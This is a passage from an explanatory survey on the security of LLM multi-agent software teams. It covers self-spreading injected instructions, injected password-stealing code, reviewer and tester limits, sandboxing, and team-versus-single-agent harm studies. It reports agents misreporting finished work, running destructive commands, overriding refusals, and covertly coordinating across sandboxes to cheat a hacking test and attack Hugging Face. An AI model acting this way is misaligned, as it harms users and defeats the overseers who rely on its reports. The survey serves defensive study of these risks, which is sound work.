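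When the first agent could message only one colleague, who then had to convert the others, few causes got past that colleague. Spread fell more steeply than *qⁿ* would predict from the first handoff, perhaps because the experimenters had tuned the prompts for teams where the first agent could reach everyone. A short warning in the role prompts made agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the threat real but currently limited, which seems fair, though Peigné and colleagues' results are a reason to check how such a warning affects agents' responses to ordinary requests.

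The low rate at the second step may rise if attackers stop relying on the agents to copy the instructions. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied separate assistants that never message each other and share only the files their users exchange, in settings that included software engineering. The self-copying instructions decayed as the assistants summarised them, so the researchers added a direction to send new files through an outside service, which reinserted a clean copy. In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, the instructions then reached 60% to 80% of the assistants and survived up to eight handoffs. Blocking the assistants from sending files to unapproved addresses cuts off the service, so the instructions can persist only if the assistants copy them.

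## Reviewers, testers and limits on action as safeguards

A block on unapproved addresses works even if every assistant has followed the self-copying instruction. Most safeguards in a software team depend instead on another agent noticing a problem.

A tester runs the program to check whether it does what the user asked. A reviewer reads the code and can ask whether each part should be there at all. A limit, such as a machine with no network connection, applies regardless of what the agents conclude. A body-mass calculator that secretly emails a stranger will pass any test of its arithmetic, but a reviewer might question why it contains email code. Without a network connection, the program can't send anything during testing, even if the reviewer approves it.

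Challenger, Inspector, the defensive rules that Wang and colleagues put in role prompts, and ChatDev's added verification loop all work only if an agent recognises the problem.

### A harmful function in finished code

In *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025) measured how well testers and reviewers catch injected code. They used AutoGen to build a coder alone, a coder with a tester, and a coder with a reviewer and a tester. Each worked through HumanEval's 164 problems. After the coder wrote a solution, they inserted a function meant to send the computer's stored passwords to an outside address, to simulate an attack by an insider or anyone else who can change the team's code.

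In some runs they inserted the function only once, after the coder's first draft, and in others they reinserted it after every new draft. The table shows how often the function survived, averaged over three runs.

| Team | GPT-4.1-mini, once | GPT-4.1-mini, every draft | Code Llama 7B, once | Code Llama 7B, every draft | Mistral 7B, once | Mistral 7B, every draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
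| Coder and tester | 92.5% | 100% | 24.4% | 100% | 27.4% | 100% |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | 1.4% | 6.7% | 19.7% | 95.7% | 21.5% | 95.1% |

The setup guarantees the 100% for the lone coder, because no agent looks at the code after the insertion. The figure doesn't show that a single agent would miss the function if asked to reread its work.

The tester's results look odd at first, because it seems to protect the team much better when the models are worse. In fact the tester never objects to the function, which has no effect on the answers. The function disappears only when a draft fails its tests and the coder writes a new one, so its chance of surviving is roughly the chance that the first draft passes. With GPT-4.1-mini, the coder-tester team solved 95.9% of the problems and the function survived in 92.5%. With Code Llama, both figures were about 24%, and with Mistral they were 30%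 and 27%. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the results fit no other reading.)

The small models therefore appeared safe only because they wrote bad code, and that safety disappears with a better coder. When the experimenters restored the function after every draft, the tester stopped nothing, whichever model was used.

The reviewer did far better with GPT-4.1-mini, although Bowers and colleagues had told it to judge only whether the code was correct. But this function wasn't hard to catch, because a routine that reads a password file looks very strange in the solution to a short puzzle, and Bowers and colleagues thought even 6.7% was high. With the two small open models, the reviewer lowered survival by only about five percentage points after either single or repeated insertions.

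Testing and reviewing also require more model calls. With GPT-4.1-mini and no attack, the coder alone made 164 calls, the coder and tester made 347, and all three agents made 529, with no clear gain in accuracy. The three-agent team's total rose to 847 when the experimenters inserted the function once and to 1,153 when they kept reinserting it.

The last figure works out to about seven calls for each of the 164 problems. A team would use that many if the reviewer rejected every draft in the three allowed rounds and the tester then ran once. Bowers and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reviewer approved the code in its final round, so the 6.7% figure holds only if a final rejection stops the code from shipping. A team that delivers its latest draft when the rounds run out would ship the function even though the reviewer had rejected it.

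A second arrangement needs fewer calls. A security agent joins the coder and tester and checks only the final program, which adds one call per problem, for a total of about 510. With GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral, the function never got through. With Code Llama, it got through 63% of the time, and the agent also flagged 27% of harmless programs, compared with less than 1% for the other two models. The comparison with the reviewer is slightly uneven because the security agent saw a version in which the program ran the function, which probably made the danger more obvious. Misleading text placed beside the function also deceived the security agent in up to 72% of cases with GPT-4.1-mini.

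Putting the check last makes sense because the most dangerous agent is often the last one that can change the code. But the check helps only if the code doesn't change afterwards. The experiment assumed that the attacker acted before the check, but a real insider with access to the stored code could wait until after it. The solutions in the experiment were also only a handful of lines long, while real projects have thousands of lines in which to hide a function.

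### Why three reviewers can be worth little more than one

If one reviewer helps, three ought to help much more. Suppose each of them catches 70% of faults and so misses 30%. If their misses are independent, the share of faults that gets past all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%.

If they all miss the same faults, 30% get through, exactly as with one reviewer, and the other two have added nothing except cost.

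Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. A simple way to model this is to say that on a share *c* of faults the three always reach the same verdict, and on the rest they judge independently. The share that slips through is then

0.3*c* + 0.027(1 − *c*),

and *c* is also the correlation between any two reviewers' misses.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this kind of correlation among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found an average of 0.39. With *c* at 0.39, about 13% of faults would get past the three reviewers, five times as many as if the reviewers erred independently. The models were judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the 13% is an illustration, not an estimate for code.

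Kohli also converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, it is

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

which for the nine judges comes to 2.18. As the panel grows, *n* can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, so hiring a hundred such judges would hardly help. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones, but the dependence was stronger among the most accurate models.

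Reviewers built on the same model are more likely to agree because they share training data and habits. A model that tends to make a certain mistake when writing code may miss the same mistake when reviewing it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models checking answers were biased towards accepting wrong ones from themselves or their own model family. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined programs written by small open models and found that failures that looked varied often came from the same faulty reasoning, which particular models repeated across programs.

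### Current models as reviewers

The most recent test is *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), in which ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each reviewed 2,180 changes to real open-source Python projects. Half the changes were wrong, and each wrong one was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers didn't know who had written each change, and they could write and run their own tests.

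Seven of the ten reviewers accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong changes. The other three, all GPT models, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct changes. No reviewer both rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in more than 19% of pairs.

The GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong changes, against 37% to 52% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. The test's design explains part of this gap, because the model that wrote each wrong change had already submitted it as finished. But a reviewer in a ChatDev-style team is in the same position, because it runs on the same model as the programmer and sees code that the programmer has submitted as finished.

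These figures are far worse than GPT-4.1-mini's in the password experiment, although the models are much more capable. The most likely reason is that the function inserted in that experiment had nothing to do with the task, whereas these changes were genuine attempts at the task that got some detail wrong. Good reviewers may therefore be much better at spotting code that shouldn't be there than at judging whether plausible code is correct.

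Asking a reviewer to look specifically for security problems can help. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers asked models to do this with their own code, using 89 programs with mathematically proven security flaws. The models recognised the flaws in 70 of them (78.7%). Models evidently write flaws that they can recognise, so a reviewer that uses the same model as the coder can still catch some of the coder's mistakes. Because all 89 programs were flawed, the result doesn't show how often the models would wrongly flag secure programs.

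### Panels and mixed models

*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent with four reviewing agents, one each for security, efficiency, correctness and readability. In the basic version, the same model filled every role. The agents worked on 280 security-relevant programming tasks for five rounds, and a conventional code scanner checked the results for flaws.

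The reviewers reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But among the programs that the panel rated as ready to use, certain flaws became more common as the rounds went on, including one that let user input decide where a website sends its visitors. The reviewers' scores also drew closer together each round, so a developer watching them would have seen growing agreement about code that still had these flaws.

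The same types of flaw survived across several models. Shared flaws are a greater security concern than random errors because an attacker who learns to exploit one can try it on software from many unrelated teams.

The pattern persisted across repeated runs and in teams that used one model for the coder and another for the reviewers. Ganesh and colleagues used the same model for every reviewer on a panel, so their results don't show how a panel of four different models would behave.

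Some evidence suggests that a second model helps. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten undetected. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Repeat reviews by Claude also varied a lot.

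Using a different model as the reviewer can also make things worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review solutions to 116 competition problems. The reviewer could rewrite the code but not run it.

| Writer | Solved without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
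| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own solutions, the number that passed didn't change. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed 3 that had failed but broke 13 that had passed. GPT-5.5 did improve its own solutions, so a model can usefully review its own work. On these problems, the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it had written the code.

Using models from two companies may also become a weaker safeguard as models get more accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them.

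### Tests that copy the bug

An agent that writes a test has to decide what the correct result is, and it can take that result from the faulty code. A test therefore isn't necessarily more objective than a review, even though the program either passes or fails.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to write tests for programs with bugs that weren't too obvious. The tests caught about 14% of the bugs when a model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code, and about 25% when it saw only the task description. Showing the model both the description and the code worked barely better than showing it the code alone, which suggests that a model largely stops using the description once it has the code. Asking it to reason step by step or to check its own tests didn't close the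 gap.

A tester agent should write its tests from the user's request, before it sees any code. This takes almost no extra effort. MetaGPT's Engineer does the opposite and tests its own program. Writing the tests first is only a partial remedy, since three-quarters of the bugs still got through. A model that has misread the request will probably misread it again when writing the tests. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites earlier work in which model-written tests clustered around the errors that models make, while people's errors were much more widely spread.

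Information from outside the team is harder to replace. Cuadron and Gupta also gave the ten models chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. Working alone, the models finished 51% of the chains. When a hidden test failed and the agent was told only that verification had failed, with one chance to repair the code, the figure rose to 59%. Starting over without the message didn't help. In a test with two of the models, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed. The extra repairs also broke working features in some chains, so repaired code needs another check even when the feedback is good.

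### Running code in isolation

AutoGen can run agents' code in a Docker container or directly on the user's computer, according to Microsoft's *Command Line Code Executor*. If a tester agent deletes everything it can reach, the user loses a temporary copy in the first case and their own files in the second.

From version 0.2.8, released in January 2024, AutoGen tried to run code in Docker by default and stopped with an error if Docker wasn't running (AG2, *Code execution in docker*, 2024). The developers said they wanted users to think about the security implications before running code locally. One setting still let users run every agent's code on their own machine (Microsoft, *Code execution in docker*, 2024).

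The redesigned library includes a function that chooses an executor automatically. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors* shows that the function uses Docker when it can and otherwise runs the code locally with a warning. This is convenient but a weaker safeguard than stopping, because an unattended team of agents will carry on and there may be nobody to read the warning. AG2's *Code Execution* advises against local execution in production.

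Containers can still leave files on the host exposed. AutoGen's tutorial connects a folder on the user's computer to the container so that the executor can save its files there, and harmful code can change or delete anything in that folder. If developers put the whole team of agents in a container, the team needs a way to start other containers to run its code. Microsoft's *Command Line Code Executors* recommends giving the team's container access to the Docker socket, the channel through which programs control Docker on the host. The agents' code then runs in a separate container without that access, but anything harmful that runs in the team's own container can use the socket to start containers that reach the host's files.

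Isolation also doesn't help once the team has delivered the program. In a container with no network connection, the password function would find only the container's own password file and couldn't send it anywhere. None of those limits apply when the user installs the program on an ordinary computer, so the people who run the software still depend on review.

### Narrow permissions

Permission limits restrict each agent to the tools and data its job requires. For example, the browser agent has no terminal, and the executor has no access to email. This directly addresses the confused deputy problem. Ma and colleagues stopped the leaks in their office experiment by making the handoffs carry the employee's permissions.

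Limits on who can change the code would have helped in several of the experiments above. Bowers and colleagues' attacker needed to alter finished code, which is much harder if only the coder can write to where the team stores it. A reviewer that can only comment or reject can't replace working code with broken code, which is what GPT-5.5 did with Claude's solutions. This restriction adds a round, because the coder has to make every correction itself.

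Permissions can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs. A coding agent must be able to write code, so a compromised one can write a harmful function without exceeding its permissions. Splitting access between agents also fails if an orchestrator can ask each of them for its part, as happened in the data theft Naik and colleagues reported.

### Asking a person first

AutoGen lets developers require a person's approval before code runs. Its tutorial turns this on for an agent that executes code, citing safety, and AG2's *Code Executors* uses the same setting so that a person can check the code. Microsoft's Agent Framework also offers an optional human in the loop.

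Approval differs from the other limits in that it holds only as well as the person's attention does. Suppose someone spots 95% of harmful commands, and an attacker gets the team to propose ten of them. If each is a separate chance to notice, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Stopping the whole job at the first harmful command would cut this to 5%, so what happens after a refusal matters as much as how carefully the person reads each command. After approving a hundred harmless commands in a day, a person will probably read the next one less carefully. A command to install a package also looks the same whether or not the package is safe.

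People may be more useful for judging results, because they can try the program and see that it is wrong without knowing why. They also needn't be very accurate. Cuadron and Gupta simulated a careless checker by rejecting correct work at random. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of chains completed by at most two percentage points, but rejecting half removed most of the benefit. However, a user who tries the finished calculator still won't notice the hidden email.

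### Fixed rules about who acts next

A developer can also fix parts of the agents' order in advance instead of leaving them to the orchestrator. For example, rules could bar the executor from acting directly after the browser agent, or require the reviewer to approve code before it runs. Ordinary software enforces these rules, so planted text can't override them.

Making agents act in a fixed order does little if planted text still gets through, as Triedman and colleagues showed by hijacking AutoGen's round-robin arrangement. Putting a reviewer between the browser agent and the executor helps only if the reviewer removes the planted text or its refusal stops the executor.

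Fixed rules can cover the content of a handoff too. In *Maat*, Elina (2026) tested a commercial system that compares each handoff with written requirements, such as a maximum discount or a required field, and stops the team if they don't match. The check uses no language model, so it can't share the agents' blind spots. Elina, who works for the company behind Maat, planted errors in six simulated businesses whose agents all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

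The rules caught errors such as a changed customer number or an inflated insurance payment. In five of the businesses, results improved by 8% to 29% when Elina left out the runs that Maat had stopped without a clear link to a verified error. In the sixth, a 12-agent software team, they improved by less than 1%. Elina attributes the smaller improvement to software agents repeatedly returning to the original specification and so correcting many errors themselves.

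The rules also stopped a lot of good work. Elina read all 94 stoppages and found that 35 (37%) were false alarms, mostly because of mistakes in the rules or in the program applying them. The first version of the paper had counted many of these false alarms as successes. If every stoppage without a clear link to a verified error counts as failed work, the software team did 23% worse with Maat than without it.

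Better rules would reduce the false alarms, but rules only cover what someone thought to write down. A discount limit is easy to express as a number, but it is harder to write a rule that a program must contain nothing the user wouldn't want. Requiring code to pass its tests before delivery would not have stopped Bowers and colleagues' password function, because the tester did not object to it.

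## Whether a team is less safe than a single agent

Reviewers and permission limits might make a team safer than a single agent, or they might only offset risks that come from using a team. Finding out which requires a comparison with a suitable single agent, which most studies of attacks on teams lack. Triedman and colleagues did not test a single agent with all the team's tools, and Bowers and colleagues tested a lone coder whose work nothing checked. A few studies do run the same model both alone and in a team, and their results are more mixed than their titles suggest.

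### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Testing whether a team is less safe than a single agent requires giving both the same model, tools and information. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a proof by Ao and colleagues that if two designs differ in their tools, retrieved material or transcript length as well as in how they coordinate, nobody can tell which difference changed the result.

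A fair comparison also has to account for computing budget. Bowers and colleagues' three-agent team made about three times as many model calls as the coder alone, so a fair test would give the lone coder about three attempts, or let it reread its work twice. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) measures how accuracy and cost change when a team replaces one agent, with the same model, tools, step limits and grading.

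The other option is to let the budget vary and report it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov did this when they compared five ways of coordinating agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6. On 100 forecasting questions, no difference between any two was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Under strict controls, the remaining effects can be too small to detect with 100 questions.

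Information is the hardest factor to hold constant when comparing the safety of a team and a single agent, because dividing it is often the point of having a team. The test shouldn't give every team member all the information the single agent gets, because that would leave out any harm or benefit from dividing it.

### One malicious request, thirteen arrangements

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) come closest to this standard in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. They took three tests of whether a single agent will help a malicious user and rebuilt them for teams. BrowserART has 100 harmful web tasks, such as phishing and fraud. OS-Harm has 44 usable misuse tasks on a desktop computer. RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious functions, including ransomware and spyware.

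The 13 arrangements used the same model, task wording and scoring rules, and differed only in the agents' roles, the links between them, their memory and the division of tools. One was a single agent with every tool. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks completed by that agent and by eight of the teams. It leaves out the other four teams, which varied in memory.

| Arrangement | Browser, GPT-4o | Code, GPT-4o | Desktop, GPT-4o | Browser, GPT-5.4 | Desktop, GPT-5.4 |
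|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| Planner and executor, outline plan | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 15.9 |
| Planner and executor, detailed plan | 5.0 | 23.1 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 15.9 |
| Planner and executor, one action at a time | 3.0 | 25.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| Planner and two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 11.4 |
| Planner and three specialists | 27.0 | 23.8 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 13.6 |
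| Planner and four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| Four specialists as peers | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 6.8 |

On the harmful coding tasks, which matter most for software teams, all 12 GPT-4o teams completed more than the single agent did. The worst team was a chain in which a design agent passed work to a coder, a reviewer and a tester, much as ChatDev does. It completed 68 of the 160 tasks, compared with 15 for the single agent. This comparison roughly supplies the single-agent baseline missing from Wang and colleagues' ChatDev experiment, although the requests here were openly harmful, whereas the malicious user in that experiment hid the harmful function inside an ordinary request.

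A developer who tested the chain only on ordinary work would not have noticed its vulnerability, because it solved 56% of harmless coding problems, close to the single agent's 58%. The paper's headline figure, that some designs were up to 3.8 times as vulnerable, comes from the browser tasks. The ratio for the coding chain is about 4.5.

Some teams were safer than a single agent. On browser tasks, a planner with one executor completed 3% to 5% of harmful requests, against 10% for one agent, and refused more of them before taking any action. Hagag and colleagues think it helped that one agent considered the whole request first. Four peers who could each see the goal completed 7%. These gains amount to three to seven tasks out of 100, so they are less certain than the large increases. The automatic grading was also imperfect. In a check of a tenth of the logs, 7% of the grades were still wrong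 after earlier corrections.

Specialists had the opposite effect on browser tasks. Each could perform only certain actions, such as clicking or filling in forms, and saw only the instruction it received from the planner. Hagag and colleagues argue that this splits up the harmful purpose, so no agent judges the whole task. That is plausible for the specialists, but it doesn't explain why refusals at the planning stage fell from 75% to between 40% and 45%, since the planner still had the entire request. Perhaps an agent whose job is to hand out work is more inclined to delegate a request than to consider refusing it.

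The memory results also count against a simple version of the fragmentation argument. If specialists comply because they see too little, showing them everyone's actions and reasoning should lower the completion rate. On browser tasks with a planner and four specialists, the rate rose from 31% to 33%. On coding tasks, it rose from 17.5% to 23.8% with a planner and fell from 20.6% to 15.0% among peers. The peer arrangement on coding tasks was the only one of six in which more shared memory consistently helped.

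The choice of model mattered at least as much. Across the three tests, 27 of GPT-4o's 36 team results were worse than its single-agent result, 7 were better and 2 were equal. For GPT-5.4, 12 were worse, 4 better and 20 equal, and no increase exceeded 4.5 percentage points, or two desktop tasks. On code, GPT-5.4 completed no harmful tasks alone and at most 2 of 160 in any team. Claude Sonnet 4 was tested only on browser tasks, where it stayed at or below 7%. Two open models did much worse there, with Qwen3-VL rising from 9% alone to 40% with two specialists, and Llama 70B from 27% to 42%.

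Moving from one agent to a team usually added risk for GPT-4o, and always did on code. For GPT-5.4, the effect nearly disappeared on code. The experiment covers only malicious users, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 teams are equally robust when the harmful instruction comes from a web page or a compromised teammate.

### Five ready-made teams

Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, tested teams much closer to what developers install. They used their tool, SafeAgents, to run five team designs and a single agent on four sets of harmful tasks, all with GPT-4o. Three of the designs had a central orchestrator, and two let agents pass work directly to one another. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks each completed.

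| Arrangement | RedCode (running harmful code) | ASB (injected instructions) | SafeArena (web tasks) | AgentHarm (tool misuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 62.5 | 81.5 | 46.0 | 57.3 |
| Magentic-One, central | 83.7 | 92.5 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| LangGraph, central | 52.8 | 75.6 | 16.8 | 19.0 |
| OpenAI Agents, central | 69.8 | 70.7 | not given | 20.5 |
| Swarm, decentralised | 73.0 | 99.0 | 15.9 | 65.9 |
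| LangGraph, decentralised | 24.5 | 84.0 | 17.6 | 27.6 |

The teams completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent in 12 of these 19 comparisons, although the paper's abstract emphasizes the vulnerabilities of teams. One of the 12 is doubtful because the published outcomes for OpenAI Agents on AgentHarm add up to 113%. Every team with a SafeArena result did better on that benchmark than the single agent.

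A low completion rate can also mean that the team was incompetent. On RedCode, the central LangGraph team completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent, but it tried and failed at another 34.9%, compared with 9.9% for the single agent. If failed attempts are counted along with successes, four of the five teams were less safe than the single agent on code.

Both studies therefore agree on code with GPT-4o but differ on web tasks. The web results may differ because of how much of the job each agent received. Magentic-One's web agent got single actions, such as clicking a button, while LangGraph's got whole subtasks. When the user asked for a forum attacking a well-known actor, Magentic-One's web agent carried out its clicks, but LangGraph's identified the forum's purpose and refused. No agent objected in 66.4% of Magentic-One's SafeArena runs, compared with 30.4% of the central LangGraph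 team's. The frameworks also have different prompts, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction size, whereas Hagag and colleagues' design mostly can.

Arora and colleagues also measured how often a team overrides a refusal, which Triedman and colleagues had shown only in individual traces. An orchestrator ignored a working agent's refusal in less than 5% of runs on every test. Teams overrode planners more often in one case, when OpenAI Agents faced injected instructions. Its planner refused and the team went ahead anyway in 43.6% of runs. Magentic-One had a related flaw in that it didn't stop when its planner declined to write a plan. The orchestrator called the next agent instead, though on AgentHarm that agent usually refused too. A rule in ordinary software that ends the job when the planner refuses would remove this flaw with almost no overhead.

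### Splitting a task without a team

Some of the extra risk may come from dividing a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, which can also be done with a single agent. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested seven agents on harmful tasks, first whole and then as a series of subtasks. All seven refused far less often when the task came in pieces, and closed models with extensive safety training had some of the largest drops. When a divided task didn't fully succeed, it was usually because the agent couldn't operate the services involved. Refusals accounted for only 2.8% to 32.1% of those cases, depending on the agent.

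GPT-5.4's strong results in teams, which seem to conflict with this, came from Hagag and colleagues' planner-led teams, where one agent read the full request before dividing it. On code, GPT-5.4 almost always refused at that stage. If a malicious user divides the request and sends each piece separately, no planner sees the full request. A cautious planner therefore protects well against a request that arrives whole, but much less well against a user patient enough to split it.

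A team that is no less safe than a single agent can still be unsafe, because single agents also carry out hazardous tasks. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) gave 49 such tasks to six models working alone. The most cautious, a Claude model, refused 59% of them, and every model fully complied with at least 14%.

### Comparisons without a malicious user

In their experiments with faulty agents, Huang and colleagues also tested a single agent. Across all their tasks, teams with no faulty agent scored 4.76 points higher than a single agent with GPT-3.5 and 5.29 points higher with GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues point out that one faulty agent could erase that gain or leave the team worse off than a single agent. Altering one agent's messages lowered GPT-4o teams' scores by 11.3 points on average, about twice the gain from collaboration.

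This sounds worse than it is, because the comparison sets a damaged team against an undamaged agent. A rough calculation shows how common faults would have to be before they cancelled the benefit. If a sound team gains *g* points over one agent and loses *L* points when it has a faulty member, and if that happens in a share *f* of jobs, the team still comes out ahead on average as long as

*f* < *g* / *L*.

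For GPT-4o with altered messages, that limit is 5.29 / 11.3, or about 47%. With a rewritten profile, which lowered the score by 18.2 points, it is 29%. Few teams would have a member that bad in a third of their jobs. However, the calculation counts all mistakes equally, which is reasonable for arithmetic questions but not for deleted files.

More recent coding comparisons are less favourable to teams even without a planted fault. *CooperBench* (2026) compared two agents that each added one feature to a shared project with a single agent that added both. The pair succeeded less often with every model tested, and letting the agents talk to each other didn't help. With larger teams, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that errors spread at 17.2 times the single-agent baseline when agents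 worked independently, and at 4.4 times when a central coordinator combined their work. Both papers' results measure performance rather than harm.

The safety comparison closest to ordinary software work comes from Anthropic's *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave teams and single agents 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and software company. The teams were better at reaching business goals but worse at following the standards of behaviour the models had been trained on. Agents working on a narrow piece of a job dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole job, and agents that behaved well failed to correct others that didn't. The gap in behaviour remained when the researchers excluded refusals, and human graders who didn't know which system they were judging also found it.

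That result is more worrying than those of the malicious-user experiments, because screening out malicious users wouldn't prevent it. It is also consistent with the hypothetical photo-sorting example, in which the programmer never received the condition about asking first.

### How far this carries over to agents of 2026

ChatDev's agents have fixed roles and last only as long as the job, but many newer agents keep their memories for weeks, hold real accounts and deal with several people. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (*Agents of Chaos*) gave six such agents email accounts, a chat server and nearly unlimited control of their own virtual machines. Two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

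In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so when pressed, it reset its own mail setup, losing its access to email without confirming that the secret was gone. In other cases, agents obeyed strangers, ran destructive commands, and passed unsafe practices on to one another. Several reported finishing jobs that were unfinished according to their machines' records.

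The eleven case studies show that these failures can happen with 2026 models, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues were looking for counterexamples, and their setup went against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software running the agents. OpenClaw isn't meant for several users who don't trust each other. Ash's mistake could also have happened without a teammate. Only the spread of bad practices between agents clearly depends on collaboration.

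*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied agents working for different people or companies, each with private files. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, using models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and sorted the failures into 20 types. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although some repeated a calculation. One agent said it had no web access because its browser tool was off, and the others accepted this, although it could have fetched pages another way. Lead agents also reported documents as "not provided" without contacting the teammate who had them.

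These failures come from separating the agents, almost by definition. But the researchers built every task so that no agent could finish it alone, which rules out a single-agent comparison. A ChatDev-style team also shares one goal and usually one set of files, so an agent has less reason to mislead its teammates and can check their claims more easily. The habit of accepting a teammate's claims is most likely to carry over to such teams, since in 2025 MAST found unchecked work in teams with a common goal.

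Evidence from working developers is more reassuring about how severe failures are. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions recorded between September 2024 and April 2026 and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 90.5% of them, the result was extra effort and lost trust, not irreversible damage. The most common complaint was that the agent broke an explicit instruction (38.3%), and 22.6% of episodes involved an agent misreporting its own work.

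Their data can't show whether teams do worse than single agents, because the researchers merged the output of any helper agents into the main agent's messages. A single agent with too much access can cause a disaster, and the worst recent accidents with coding tools don't obviously involve teams. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* describes how Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a car-rental software company's live database and its backups with one command. The hosting company later recovered the data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* covers a user's account of Claude Code following shortcuts out of a test folder and deleting about 48,000 live files.

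### Twelve hundred agents that were meant to work alone

The most serious documented case of cooperation between agents happened at OpenAI in July 2026, among agents that nobody had set up as a team. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with reduced safeguards and in separate sandboxes. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another through an internal software store. They used these messages to help each other cheat on the test, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

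The agents described in Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* developed some of the structure that ChatDev's designers had to write into prompts. They shared tools and stolen credentials and broke large problems into smaller assignments. According to the investigation, one agent became a coordinator and issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed its assignments further down.

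Cooperation almost certainly made the attack bigger, because hundreds of agents could use what one discovered. It is less clear whether cooperation made them more willing to attack. They were already looking for ways to cheat, and no published experiment has run the same model through the same test without the message board. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that an internal research prototype, never intended for release, drove most of the activity. The incident is a poor basis for estimating how often commercial coding teams fail, but it weakens the assumption that agents cooperate only where a developer has connected them.

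### Do stronger models remove these failures or hide them?

Good evidence supports the optimistic view that ChatDev's failure rates mostly reflect the models of 2023 and 2024, and that collaboration will look safer with each model release. GPT-5.4 wrote almost no malicious functions in any of the team arrangements that made GPT-4o worse. Teams running on GPT-5.5 resisted every planted instruction in Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark. Tang and colleagues found that developers' objections became less frequent over time.

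The desktop results are an exception. GPT-5.4 working alone completed 11.4% of the harmful desktop tasks, compared with 4.5% for GPT-4o. It could also do 42% of the ordinary desktop tasks, compared with 2% for GPT-4o, so some of GPT-4o's apparent safety came from its inability to use a computer. Better models lose that protection, and they end up safer only if their refusals improve faster than their skills.

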